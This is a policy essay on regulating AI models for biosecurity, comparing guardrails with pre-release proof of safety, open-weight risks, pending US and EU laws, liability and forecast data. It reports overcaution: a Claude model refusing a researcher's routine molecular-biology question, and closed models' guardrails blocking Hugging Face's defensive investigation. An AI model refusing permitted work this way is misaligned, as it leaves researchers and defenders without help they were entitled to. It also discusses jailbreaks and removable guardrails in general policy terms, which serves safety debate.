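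Even with a clear definition, testers have to rely on harmless stand-ins or on predictions about variants that scientists have already studied. They also cannot use the refusal tests they use for chatbots. Chan and colleagues cite SPIKE-Bench, a benchmark on which language models' refusals were a poor predictor of the risk of the protein sequences the models generated.

Some protein designers reply that a design on a computer is not a hazard until somebody makes it, and that most designs fail in the laboratory. This fairly describes many current tools and is a good reason to strengthen synthesis screening, but it becomes less reassuring as the tools improve. If one design in 1,000 works, an attacker has to make and test about 1,000 to get one success, but if one in ten works, about ten are enough. Rivera expects tools to improve in this way and thinks it would be better to catch a threat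 at the design stage.

The tools are also becoming easier to use. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents could carry out the first steps in using biological tools, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. They did not show that an agent could complete a dangerous design, and they recommend testing for that. Still, an assessment that relies on a tool being too difficult for novices could become outdated even if the tool doesn't change.

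It is probably most sensible to test first and restrict only the tools that fail. Rivera suggests that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories host high-risk models under tiered access, which would spare university groups most of the cost. Scientists could also bring their own code to the model, as they do in a trusted research environment, although this would be less convenient than having a copy. Liu and colleagues propose similar tiers for AI agents. They would block everyone from getting help with evading DNA screening, but offer tiered access to help with designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory robots.

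### What openness is worth

Researchers can turn to open-weight models when guardrails wrongly block them. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small test using one question about removing human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The molecular biologist who wrote the question gave 85% to each of two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 75% to the older Claude Opus 5. One question marked by one person is little evidence of the models' general quality, but an ordinary researcher who is refused now has a good free alternative.

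A laboratory that runs its own copy can also keep unpublished work private and avoid the risk that a company will change or withdraw the model during a project. Outside researchers can study the model directly, so they rely less on the developer's account of its safety.

There is evidence that open models can also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, it first tried advanced closed models, but their guardrails misclassified the work as an attack. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and urged governments not to ban open weights.

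The argument that public weights help defenders is weaker in biology than in software. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of finding it, but even the ambitious target for developing a new vaccine is 100 days, and people then have to make and distribute it. If attackers and vaccine researchers got the same model on the same day, the attackers could have a long head start. Known defenders can also get capable models through managed access, so they gain less from public weights than attackers with no legitimate purpose do.

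CFG's *Beyond the binary* found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, and infers their benefits from research on open science and open-source software. Those benefits may well be large, but a rule that stopped only the models most dangerous in biology would preserve most of them. General-purpose models are the hard cases because, unless filtering works much better than it has so far, a developer who publishes a model's programming ability also publishes its virology ability.

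Opponents also doubt that restrictions would work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares weights to encryption software, which anyone can copy instantly, rather than to the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. It argues that closing access alone moves the danger to places that are harder to see and govern, and it argues for controls on computing hardware over closing access. This is a strong objection to recalling a model after publication, but a weaker one to restricting it beforehand, when one company still holds the only copy.

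### How much time a rule on closed models buys

If a government regulated hosted models but not open-weight ones, the public would be protected only until an open-weight model caught up. The best recent estimate of that delay comes from computer security. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

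The lag in biology could be longer or shorter, although SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was "a few months" behind covered both fields. The tests may also slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because the institute did not tune the models for the tasks.

Requiring a laboratory trial only for hosted models makes little sense when open-weight models are four to seven months behind them. The largest trial so far took about eight months to produce results. While a company waited for such a trial, an equally capable open-weight model could come out without a trial or lasting guardrails.

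Stronger guardrails on hosted models are easier to justify, since a developer can apply them immediately. Suppose an unguarded model would cause an expected 1,000 deaths a year and guardrails would prevent 80% of them. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months, the guardrails will have prevented an expected 400 deaths. The benefit recurs with each more capable generation, as long as open-weight models continue to lag behind. But the models that anyone can download keep improving, so guardrails on hosted models cannot keep a given capability out of reach for long.

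Extending the rule to open-weight models would require cooperation from China. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In a speech the next day, President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source development but also warned about AI's advance. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) suggests that limits may now be necessary. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) describes how Kimi K3's release renewed a debate in Washington about restricting Chinese models. An American ban might reduce American businesses' use of these models, but it would not remove copies elsewhere. RAND (2026) warns that several of the nine measures in its biosecurity strategy, which include safeguards for open models, lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

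The largest models are so big that most people will use a copy on someone else's servers. Kimi K3, for example, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, far too much for an ordinary laptop to run. The companies that run the servers could check users and add classifiers. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes a July 2026 industry statement that supports proportionate safeguards for hosting but opposes tying them to publication itself. Such safeguards would stop some novices, but not a group that can afford its own hardware, and smaller models will probably become more capable.

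Governments can also use the delay to strengthen other defences. Claude Mythos 5.2 was released in November 2026. If open-weight models catch up in biology as fast as they have in computer security, an equally capable one will be available between March and June 2027, before the new American rules on DNA screening take full effect.

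## Writing the requirement into law

A legislator who wants to set a condition on releasing AI models has to decide which models the law covers, who tests them, how much evidence is enough and who decides whether a model may be released. The law also needs a deadline, rules for the period after release and a penalty. One weak clause can make the others ineffective. For instance, a strict standard of proof achieves little if the reviewer has a month to apply it and the company may release the model after that regardless.

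American federal law does not require any evaluation of a model's risks before release, as the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, points out in its draft *AI Threat Prevention Act* of 4 December 2026. California tried to write such a requirement into law in 2024.

### From proof to disclosure in California

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Under its early text, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying to a new state office, under penalty of perjury, that its model had no hazardous capability. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to create a biological weapon that could cause mass casualties. In the first version, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had such a capability or came close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and for changes people might make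 after training. A later version required "reasonable assurance" of the same thing.

This was very close to a pre-deployment demonstration. Critics, particularly supporters of open-weight models, objected that a developer could not vouch for what strangers might later train a model to do, and that the threat of a perjury charge would frighten honest companies. Amendments in the summer of 2024 removed the certificate. In August, Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a negligence standard under which courts consider how sensibly the developer behaved. A developer could meet that standard with good guardrails, even if it could not say exactly what the model could do.

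Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reports that many saw the veto as protecting OpenAI. Newsom's stated objection was that the bill singled out large, expensive models, although a small, specialised one might be just as dangerous. That is a fair point about biology, where some of the most worrying tools are small.

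SB 53, the law that California passed instead, has been in force since January 2026 and mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on each new model at release. It must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A company can set a lax threshold and still comply. But if it breaks its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so policies like Anthropic's are no longer purely voluntary in California.

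New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026 to increase transparency and accountability in the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

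European law requires more. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them under the EU's AI Act, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply, and the code lists chemical and biological weapons among the risks that every signatory must examine. A signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, goes ahead only if it judges that the model meets them, and sends a report to the European Commission's AI Office. It does not need the office's approval to release the model, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer or order it to restrict or withdraw a model. In effect, the EU requires guardrails where the risk warrants them, for open-weight models as well as hosted ones.

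### What Washington is considering

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, the order directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

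The American AI Security Act would make a review mandatory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, relies instead on publication and outside assessors, backed by an emergency power to stop a model.

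In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would create a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take precautions against harming others. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September. An older Senate bill, S. 2938, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying with a Department of Energy evaluation programme, according to the copy on Congress.wiki.

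| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | Testing and guardrails, which the developer judges for itself |
| California SB 53 | In force | Disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed the legislature in May 2026 | Mainly disclosure |
| Executive order of 2 June | In effect | Nothing compulsory for developers |
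| American AI Security Act | In two House committees | Government review, then whatever changes the reviewer recommends |
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee, with a rewrite under way | Disclosure and continuing outside assessment |
| Senate duty-of-care proposal | Under negotiation when last reported in September | Guardrails, with a government power to block release |
| S. 2938 | Introduced in the Senate | Government evaluation before deployment |
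| AI Threat Prevention Act | An advocacy group's draft | Independent testing before use or release, and a ban on the most dangerous systems |

The American bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

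Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes there and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. A compulsory review that Trump opposed would therefore need votes from at least 11 Republican senators.

### Which models, and compared with what

The FRONTIER Act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer therefore knows before training whether the law will apply. SB 53 uses the same figure, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that. The FRONTIER Act would usually not cover a biological design tool, even one trained with enough computing power, because it is not general-purpose.

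The official in charge could raise the 10²⁶ limit but not lower it, which is a mistake if training becomes more efficient. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a dangerous model takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today and that this number halves each year. After two years, a developer could build the same model with 10²⁶ operations and escape the law. The American AI Security Act leaves the definition of a covered model to the Commerce Department, working with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA). Commerce could therefore write a definition based on capability and keep it up to date, though the review could not begin until Commerce had written the definition.

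The FRONTIER Act also requires a continuing outside assessment only for "very large" developers, defined as those that have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. These limits spare start-ups, but a smaller company could publish the weights of a leading model without any such assessment, even though the danger from a downloadable model doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

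A legal definition also has to choose a baseline. The FRONTIER Act counts a risk as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident. One listed way is by providing help with a biological weapon when that help is "not publicly available". This covers attacks far smaller than the pandemics that most concern the companies. The bill then excludes information that people could get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore could not invoke that exclusion by pointing to a rival's chatbot, which avoids the moving baseline. But it might still argue that anything people can get from a free open-weight model is already "publicly available". Using the same wording in both places would close this gap.

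### Who does the testing

The American AI Security Act would have the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, check AI models for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would have to give the agency access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version.

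The NSA is well qualified to test a model's hacking ability but probably has few virologists. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA could get the biology expertise it needs by borrowing biologists from the national laboratories and hiring specialist groups for particular tests. The regulations should also entitle the agency to a version of the model without guardrails.

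The law's effect also depends heavily on how it defines a substantial modification. If only changes to the model itself trigger a new review, a company could pass with strict classifiers and relax them a month later. SecureBio's repeated tests of GPT-5.5 showed that refusals can fall quickly. The FRONTIER Act's definition is better for this purpose because it covers significant changes in deployment that call for a new risk assessment, and it lists publishing the weights as an example.

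Under the FRONTIER Act, the testers would be private "independent verification organizations" with a federal licence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats* reports that OpenAI supports this provision and describes it as a duty to embed independent evaluators. The Act's text requires continuing assessment, with timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, but it doesn't use the word "embed" or require anyone to work in the company's offices. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that Anthropic has promised outside evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, which is closer to embedding.

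The developer would choose and pay its own verifier, which would give the verifier a reason to be lenient. The bill guards against this mainly through licensing. Applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the government must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved prove to lack adequate protection. A verifier can keep its licence if it identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it, so verifiers have good reason to put their warnings in writing.

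### How much proof is enough

A short review deadline limits how much proof a law can require, whatever standard of proof it sets. The NSA would have 30 days for a review and could extend it once by another 30. The largest laboratory trial of uplift so far ran for eight weeks, so a trial of that length would leave only four of the 60 days to recruit and train volunteers and analyse the results. The NSA would therefore have to rely on benchmarks, red-teaming and whatever work the developer had already done.

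A developer that expects a hard review could start a trial months earlier on an unfinished version of the model, but it will do this only if it knows what result would satisfy the reviewer. Under the American AI Security Act, release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations. The NSA could recommend better classifiers, vetting of users, or more evidence that the model does not help with dangerous biology, so the law could in effect require guardrails for one model and proof for another. Unless the regulations set a threshold, the NSA would have to invent one for each model, and a company would struggle to predict whether it would pass.

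Under the FRONTIER Act, guardrails and other measures are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. This standard could excuse a careless developer whose model is very useful. For example, a model expected to save 10,000 lives through medical research and cause 1,000 deaths through misuse would meet the standard even if its developer left out a cheap classifier that would prevent 800 of those deaths.

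A duty of care would probably handle this case better, because courts judging negligence often ask whether a precaution justified the burden it imposed. But courts normally consider negligence after somebody has suffered harm, which is too late to prevent a pandemic. That is presumably why the Senate negotiators want to combine the duty with a power to block release.

The wording also determines who benefits when tests are inconclusive. Under the FRONTIER Act, such tests might well be enough for the Commerce Secretary to stop a model, even though the Act's requirements seem to favour the developer. The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk" and, if the developer requests a hearing, show that adequate evidence supports the order. But the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of serious harm, so the Secretary doesn't have to show that the harm itself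 is imminent. An official could argue that high benchmark scores and a trial too small to rule out uplift together amount to such a risk. The courts could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

The Future of Life Institute's draft comes closest to requiring proof. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys a covered system, and it would ban the most dangerous systems. Because the testing requirement applies to use as well as release, it would cover a model that a company keeps for its own staff. Under the ban, a developer could not respond to a failed test by adding stronger guardrails and releasing the model anyway. This is attractive if nobody can build adequate guardrails, but it could keep the best model for vaccine research out of vetted laboratories.

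### When the reviewer runs out of time

Gottheimer's bill, the American AI Security Act, would let a developer release its model if the government does not finish the review in time. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, used to treat an unclear result as a reason for stronger guardrails.

Without default release, an agency could ban a model by never answering, much as the wait for a new review body held up some biological research. A firm deadline also gives the agency a reason to ask Congress for enough staff.

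Default release is most likely when the agency is busiest. Suppose developers submit five models every 60 days and the NSA can properly review two. With default release, three of the five go on sale without a finished review. Without it, three more models join the queue every 60 days, and after a year about 18 are waiting. The remedy for both problems is more reviewers.

If time runs out, a better default would be to let the developer release the model with its strongest biology guardrails in place and the sensitive capabilities limited to vetted users until the review ends. Programmers and most other customers would get the model on time, and the agency could not block the release by failing to act. This would not work for open weights, so a law should probably make their developers wait for an answer. The 60 days should also start only when the reviewer has everything it needs, or a company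 could use them up by handing over documents slowly.

Without a procedure, decisions can be hasty as well as slow. In the improvised response to Fable's release, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model. SecureBio says Anthropic responded by withdrawing it worldwide. The department has since lifted the restriction but keeps the right to reimpose it.

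The FRONTIER Act would give such decisions a firmer legal basis. The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the risk was too urgent. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. No other official, including the president, could limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised orders, but nobody else could act if the Secretary would not.

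### After the release

A law that relies on guardrails has to require continued checks on them after release. The FRONTIER Act requires a verifier to report at least every six months. If the verifier finds that an earlier favourable report is no longer valid, it must tell the government and the company within seven days. The company then has seven days to answer, and the verifier has seven more to judge whether the answer is adequate. If the danger is imminent, the verifier must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

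This is about as fast as the one-month deadline in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. Surprisingly, though, the bill does not penalize a company that answers on time but declines to make the recommended changes. Its penalties cover failing to hire a verifier, denying it access, and missing a report. The verifier can call the company's answer inadequate, and the government can order another assessment, but the government can compel a change only through an emergency order.

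Two narrower House bills also deal with the period after release. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow a model it considers too dangerous, and require them to build the means to do so, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The AI Incident Reporting Act would require only disclosure, giving developers seven days to report dangerous discoveries, including biological threats, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A reporting law would impose little burden and would let the government learn how often guardrails fail, which nobody outside the companies knows now.

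None of these powers would do much to restrict a model whose weights are already public. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act covers modified versions of a model and binds the developer, related companies and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else with a copy would probably be free to keep using it.

### Penalties and liability

A fixed fine deters small companies more than large ones. The FRONTIER Act would fine companies up to $1 million a day for violating its assessment rules. A company that only just counts as very large takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine would take more than a fifth of its daily revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and would lose less than 1%. The EU's maximum fine for these models is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the larger company,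 that is $1.5 billion. The American fine would take about four years to reach that amount, even at the maximum rate.

Defying an emergency order would carry far heavier penalties, with fines of up to $10 million a day and up to ten years in prison for anyone who did so wilfully. The prison term is probably the better deterrent, because a rich company can pay a fine out of the model's profits.

Victims may also be able to sue. The threat of a lawsuit should encourage developers to be careful, but it can also discourage them from testing, because if a company finds uplift and releases the model anyway, its test results are evidence that it knew of the danger, and it can no longer claim ignorance.

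SecureBio proposes a *safe harbour* that would protect developers from liability if they submitted their models for independent testing early and dealt with the risks the testers found. SecureBio would also require independent biological testing of any model the government buys or deploys. That would give companies a commercial reason to take part, though it would have little effect on those that don't want government customers.

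A safe harbour is easier to justify for pandemics than for smaller attacks. No company could pay for the damage of a pandemic, so the threat of being sued for more than it owns adds little deterrence, and the public loses little by giving up that threat in exchange for better tests. But a company could compensate the victims of an attack that injured 50 people, and protecting it from their lawsuits would leave them worse off. Legislators could limit the protection to damages above a high figure.

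If any independent test qualified developers for legal protection, they would look for the easiest one. The law should therefore protect a developer only against the risks that an approved tester examined, and only while the developer keeps its guardrails working. Protection should end if the developer learns of a universal jailbreak and does nothing about it.

The FRONTIER Act would instead protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Small testing groups might not be able to work without this protection, because insurers would be reluctant to cover their liability for a pandemic. But a careless verifier would then risk little more than losing its licence.

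### The case against mandatory review

In his response to the June order, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, Gottheimer accepts that Anthropic cooperated with the government over Mythos but argues that nobody can count on every company to do the same. This seems right, though many opponents of a legal requirement think voluntary cooperation is enough. A voluntary review mostly reaches companies that would have been careful anyway, and a company that delays its model for a review loses sales to one that does not.

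Cost is a more serious objection. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Trump wrote in September that the regulation AI leaders were calling for would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against rushing. A 60-day review would be expensive but hardly ruinous for a company that spends billions on a model, and much of it could overlap with the company's own tests. The greater harm may be to patients and researchers who have to wait for a better model. Giving vetted laboratories early access during the review would reduce that harm.

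The government may also lack the people to do the job. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Congress has not formally authorised the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. A June draft would have authorised it and provided $100 million a year for three years. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers partly to get round the shortage, but they would take time to appear. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year after the first suitable licence was issued to hire a verifier. If the bill became law at the start of 2027, the first assessment might not begin until mid-2028 or later.

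Opponents of licensing also fear *capture*, in which companies come to influence the decisions of their regulator. The best-qualified reviewers have often worked for an AI company or hope to, and a large developer may welcome rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. OpenAI's support for outside evaluators could reflect that motive or a sincere worry about safety. Capture would be easier to spot if the regulator published the reasons for each decision. Publishing them is harder for an intelligence agency than for the Commerce Department, which is one argument against giving the whole job to the NSA.

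Federal law could also end up weaker than the state laws it replaces. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over disclosure, outside audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risk. Trahan's office told Saxena that the federal bill would take over the area covered by the California, New York and Illinois laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) gave a similar warning about the June draft, whose ban on state rules would have lasted three years. The July bill's ban has no end date. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's rewrite would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, making the federal law a national minimum.

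The remaining concern is foreign competition. If leading open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail hosted ones in biology by the same four to seven months as in computer security, a 60-day review would use up about 30% to 50% of an American company's lead. Gottheimer says that America can beat China and still protect people from serious risks. His China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, but private users could still download them. A developer could keep improving its finished model during the review, so it would lose sales more than technical progress. The review would also protect the public less if an equally capable Chinese model came out in the meantime, which is another reason to keep the deadline short.

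## Comparing the two options for a given model

A law can settle who decides about a model, but whoever decides can still be wrong. With proof before deployment, a dangerous model may pass its test, or a safe one may fail and stay off the market. With guardrails, an attacker may get past them, or they may block a researcher with a good reason for asking.

### How bad each mistake is

Passing a dangerous model as safe is usually the most serious mistake, because the developer then releases it with ordinary controls and the mistake may stay hidden until an attack.

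Holding back a safe model may also cause deaths by delaying a treatment, though nobody can identify the patients. The developer is more likely to correct this mistake, because it loses money every day it holds the model back and so has a strong reason to pay for a better test.

Guardrails often fail only partially, since one forbidden answer may not be enough for an attack. Wrongly blocking a researcher happens far more often but does the least harm each time, and the researcher can usually try another model.

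Paying customers complain when a classifier wrongly blocks them, but companies get no similar feedback when it prevents an attack. Companies are therefore likely to loosen their guardrails over time, even without new evidence that this is safe. A regulator that approves models probably faces the opposite pressure, since the public would blame it much more for an attack than for a delayed vaccine.

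### A worked comparison

A simple calculation can put all four mistakes on one scale. Every number here is invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary and combine deaths, lost research and money.

| Input | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model gives serious uplift | q | 0.2 |
| Loss if a dangerous model goes out unguarded | L | 100 |
| Share of that loss that guardrails prevent | g | 0.8 |
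| Cost of guardrails, including blocked research | c | 2 |
| Share of dangerous models that pass the test | m | 0.3 |
| Share of safe models that fail the test | f | 0.2 |
| Cost of withholding a model | W | 10 |
| Cost of testing a model | T | 1 |

With guardrails alone, the developer pays for the guardrails and the public bears whatever harm they fail to prevent:

c + qL(1 − g) = 2 + 0.2 × 100 × 0.2 = 6.

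With proof alone, the developer withholds models that fail and releases the others unguarded. Of every 100 models, 20 are dangerous, and 6 of those pass. The other 14 fail, as do 16 safe ones, so the share that fails is F = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f = 0.3. The expected cost per model is

T + qmL + FW = 1 + 6 + 3 = 10.

If the developer does both, it withholds models that fail and puts guardrails on those that pass:

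T + qmL(1 − g) + (1 − F)c + FW = 1 + 1.2 + 1.4 + 3 = 6.6.

The next table repeats the calculation with much weaker guardrails, and then with the original guardrails and twice the loss. It adds two cruder policies for comparison.

| Policy | Original values | Guardrails prevent only 0.1 | Loss is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release every model with no test or guardrails | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Withhold every model without testing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
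| Guardrails alone | 6 | 20 | 10 |
| Proof alone | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Both | 6.6 | 10.8 | 7.8 |

With the original values, guardrails do better than proof because they let through 20% of the potential harm, while the test lets through 30% and also keeps safe models off the market. Adding the test to the guardrails slightly increases the expected loss. The test changes only what happens to the models that fail it, and 47% of those are dangerous. Releasing a failed model with guardrails has an expected loss of 11.3, compared with 10 for withholding it. The test therefore reduces the loss by 1.3 for the three models in ten that fail, or 0.4 per model tested, but testing adds 1 per model.

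The cost of guardrails alone is 22 − 20g, where g is the share of the harm they prevent. This equals the cost of proof alone, which is 10, when guardrails prevent 60% of the harm. If they prevent only a tenth, as they might for an open-weight model whose users can remove them, guardrails alone cost twice as much as proof alone. But proof does no better here than withholding every model untested, because the benefit of testing only equals its cost. If the test missed 15% of dangerous models instead of 30%, the cost of proof alone would fall to 7.3. Better tests are therefore especially valuable for models that guardrails cannot protect.

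Doubling the loss, L, makes it worthwhile to test a guarded model. Guardrails alone cost 2 + 0.04L and guardrails plus testing cost 5.4 + 0.012L, so adding the test lowers the total cost once L is above about 121. This is because most of the cost of testing is fixed, while the harm that gets past guardrails grows with L. Proof alone now costs more than withholding every model, and would cost less only if the test missed fewer than about 14% of dangerous models.

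Adding stronger guardrails only to the models that fail the test would cost 10.4 with the original values, much more than guarding every model. A pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 8.6%, but guardrails would still prevent an expected loss of 6.9 at a cost of 2. Dropping them makes sense only if the chance falls below 2.5%, which would require a test that misses fewer than about 8% of dangerous models.

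The calculation probably overstates the benefit of doing both, because it assumes that guardrails work equally well on the models that the test wrongly passes. Testers may fail to recognise a model's dangerous help because it looks like ordinary biology, and a classifier might miss it for the same reason. If guardrails prevented only 40% of the harm from those models, the loss from doing both would be 9 instead of 6.6.

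### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

Nobody can measure most of these inputs, but some people have tried to forecast the overall risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

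The institute asked participants to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a specified capability. For two versions of one scenario, they also estimated the effect of safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
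| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make living influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The 0.3% figure includes the effect of any AI progress participants expected by 2028, so it is not quite an estimate for a world without AI. That effect is probably small, because most participants thought the capabilities in the survey would arrive between 2030 and 2040.

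The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already had one of those capabilities in April 2025, when it matched the top team of virologists on the test. Taken literally, this means the median expert should now put the annual risk at 1.5%, five times the original estimate. But the experts may have assumed that a model able to pass the test would also have many other abilities. If o3 lacked them, the early result should reduce people's confidence in the test as a warning sign, as well as raise their estimate of the danger.

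Safeguards remove an estimated 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added to the annual risk of an epidemic, or about nine-tenths. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, this reduction would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year.

Using nine-tenths as the value of g in the calculation above would be a mistake, because the scenario changes three things together. In it, governments require the most advanced models to be proprietary, which rules out publishing their weights, developers protect those models against jailbreaks, and major economies require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The abstract of the survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, calls the first two "LLM safeguards", which most readers would probably take to mean refusals and classifiers.

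Many divisions of the credit would give the same drop from 1.25% to 0.4%. The measures on models might cut the risk by half and screening might cut the remainder by 36%, or the measures on models might cut it by only 20% and screening might cut the remainder by 60%. The Institute for Progress would probably favour a split like the second, since it considers synthetic DNA the best place to interrupt an attack. It estimates that screening would need to cover roughly 80% of commercial suppliers to reduce the risk meaningfully. The division between closed weights and protection against jailbreaks also matters, because a developer can add classifiers by itself but cannot stop a rival from publishing an equally capable model.

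The Forecasting Research Institute later asked forecasters about the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues reported. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most of them slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results. Superforecasters had predicted the trial better than specialists in biosecurity or virology, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 46 experts. The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double. They evidently expect much of any laboratory gain not to carry over to attacks, so a threshold for uplift should not assume that the risk of an attack rises in proportion to laboratory uplift.

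Some people think all these estimates give too little weight to motive. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that "having the skill set doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon".

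This is a good argument against assuming that every capable person is a potential attacker, and it should lower anyone's estimate of L. It is less reassuring about new models, because people who spend years earning a doctorate have careers to lose and are not a random sample of the people AI might help. The absence of a very large attack so far also doesn't rule out much. If the annual risk of one had been 1.5% for the past 25 years, there would still have been a 69% chance of seeing none.

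### Defences outside the release decision

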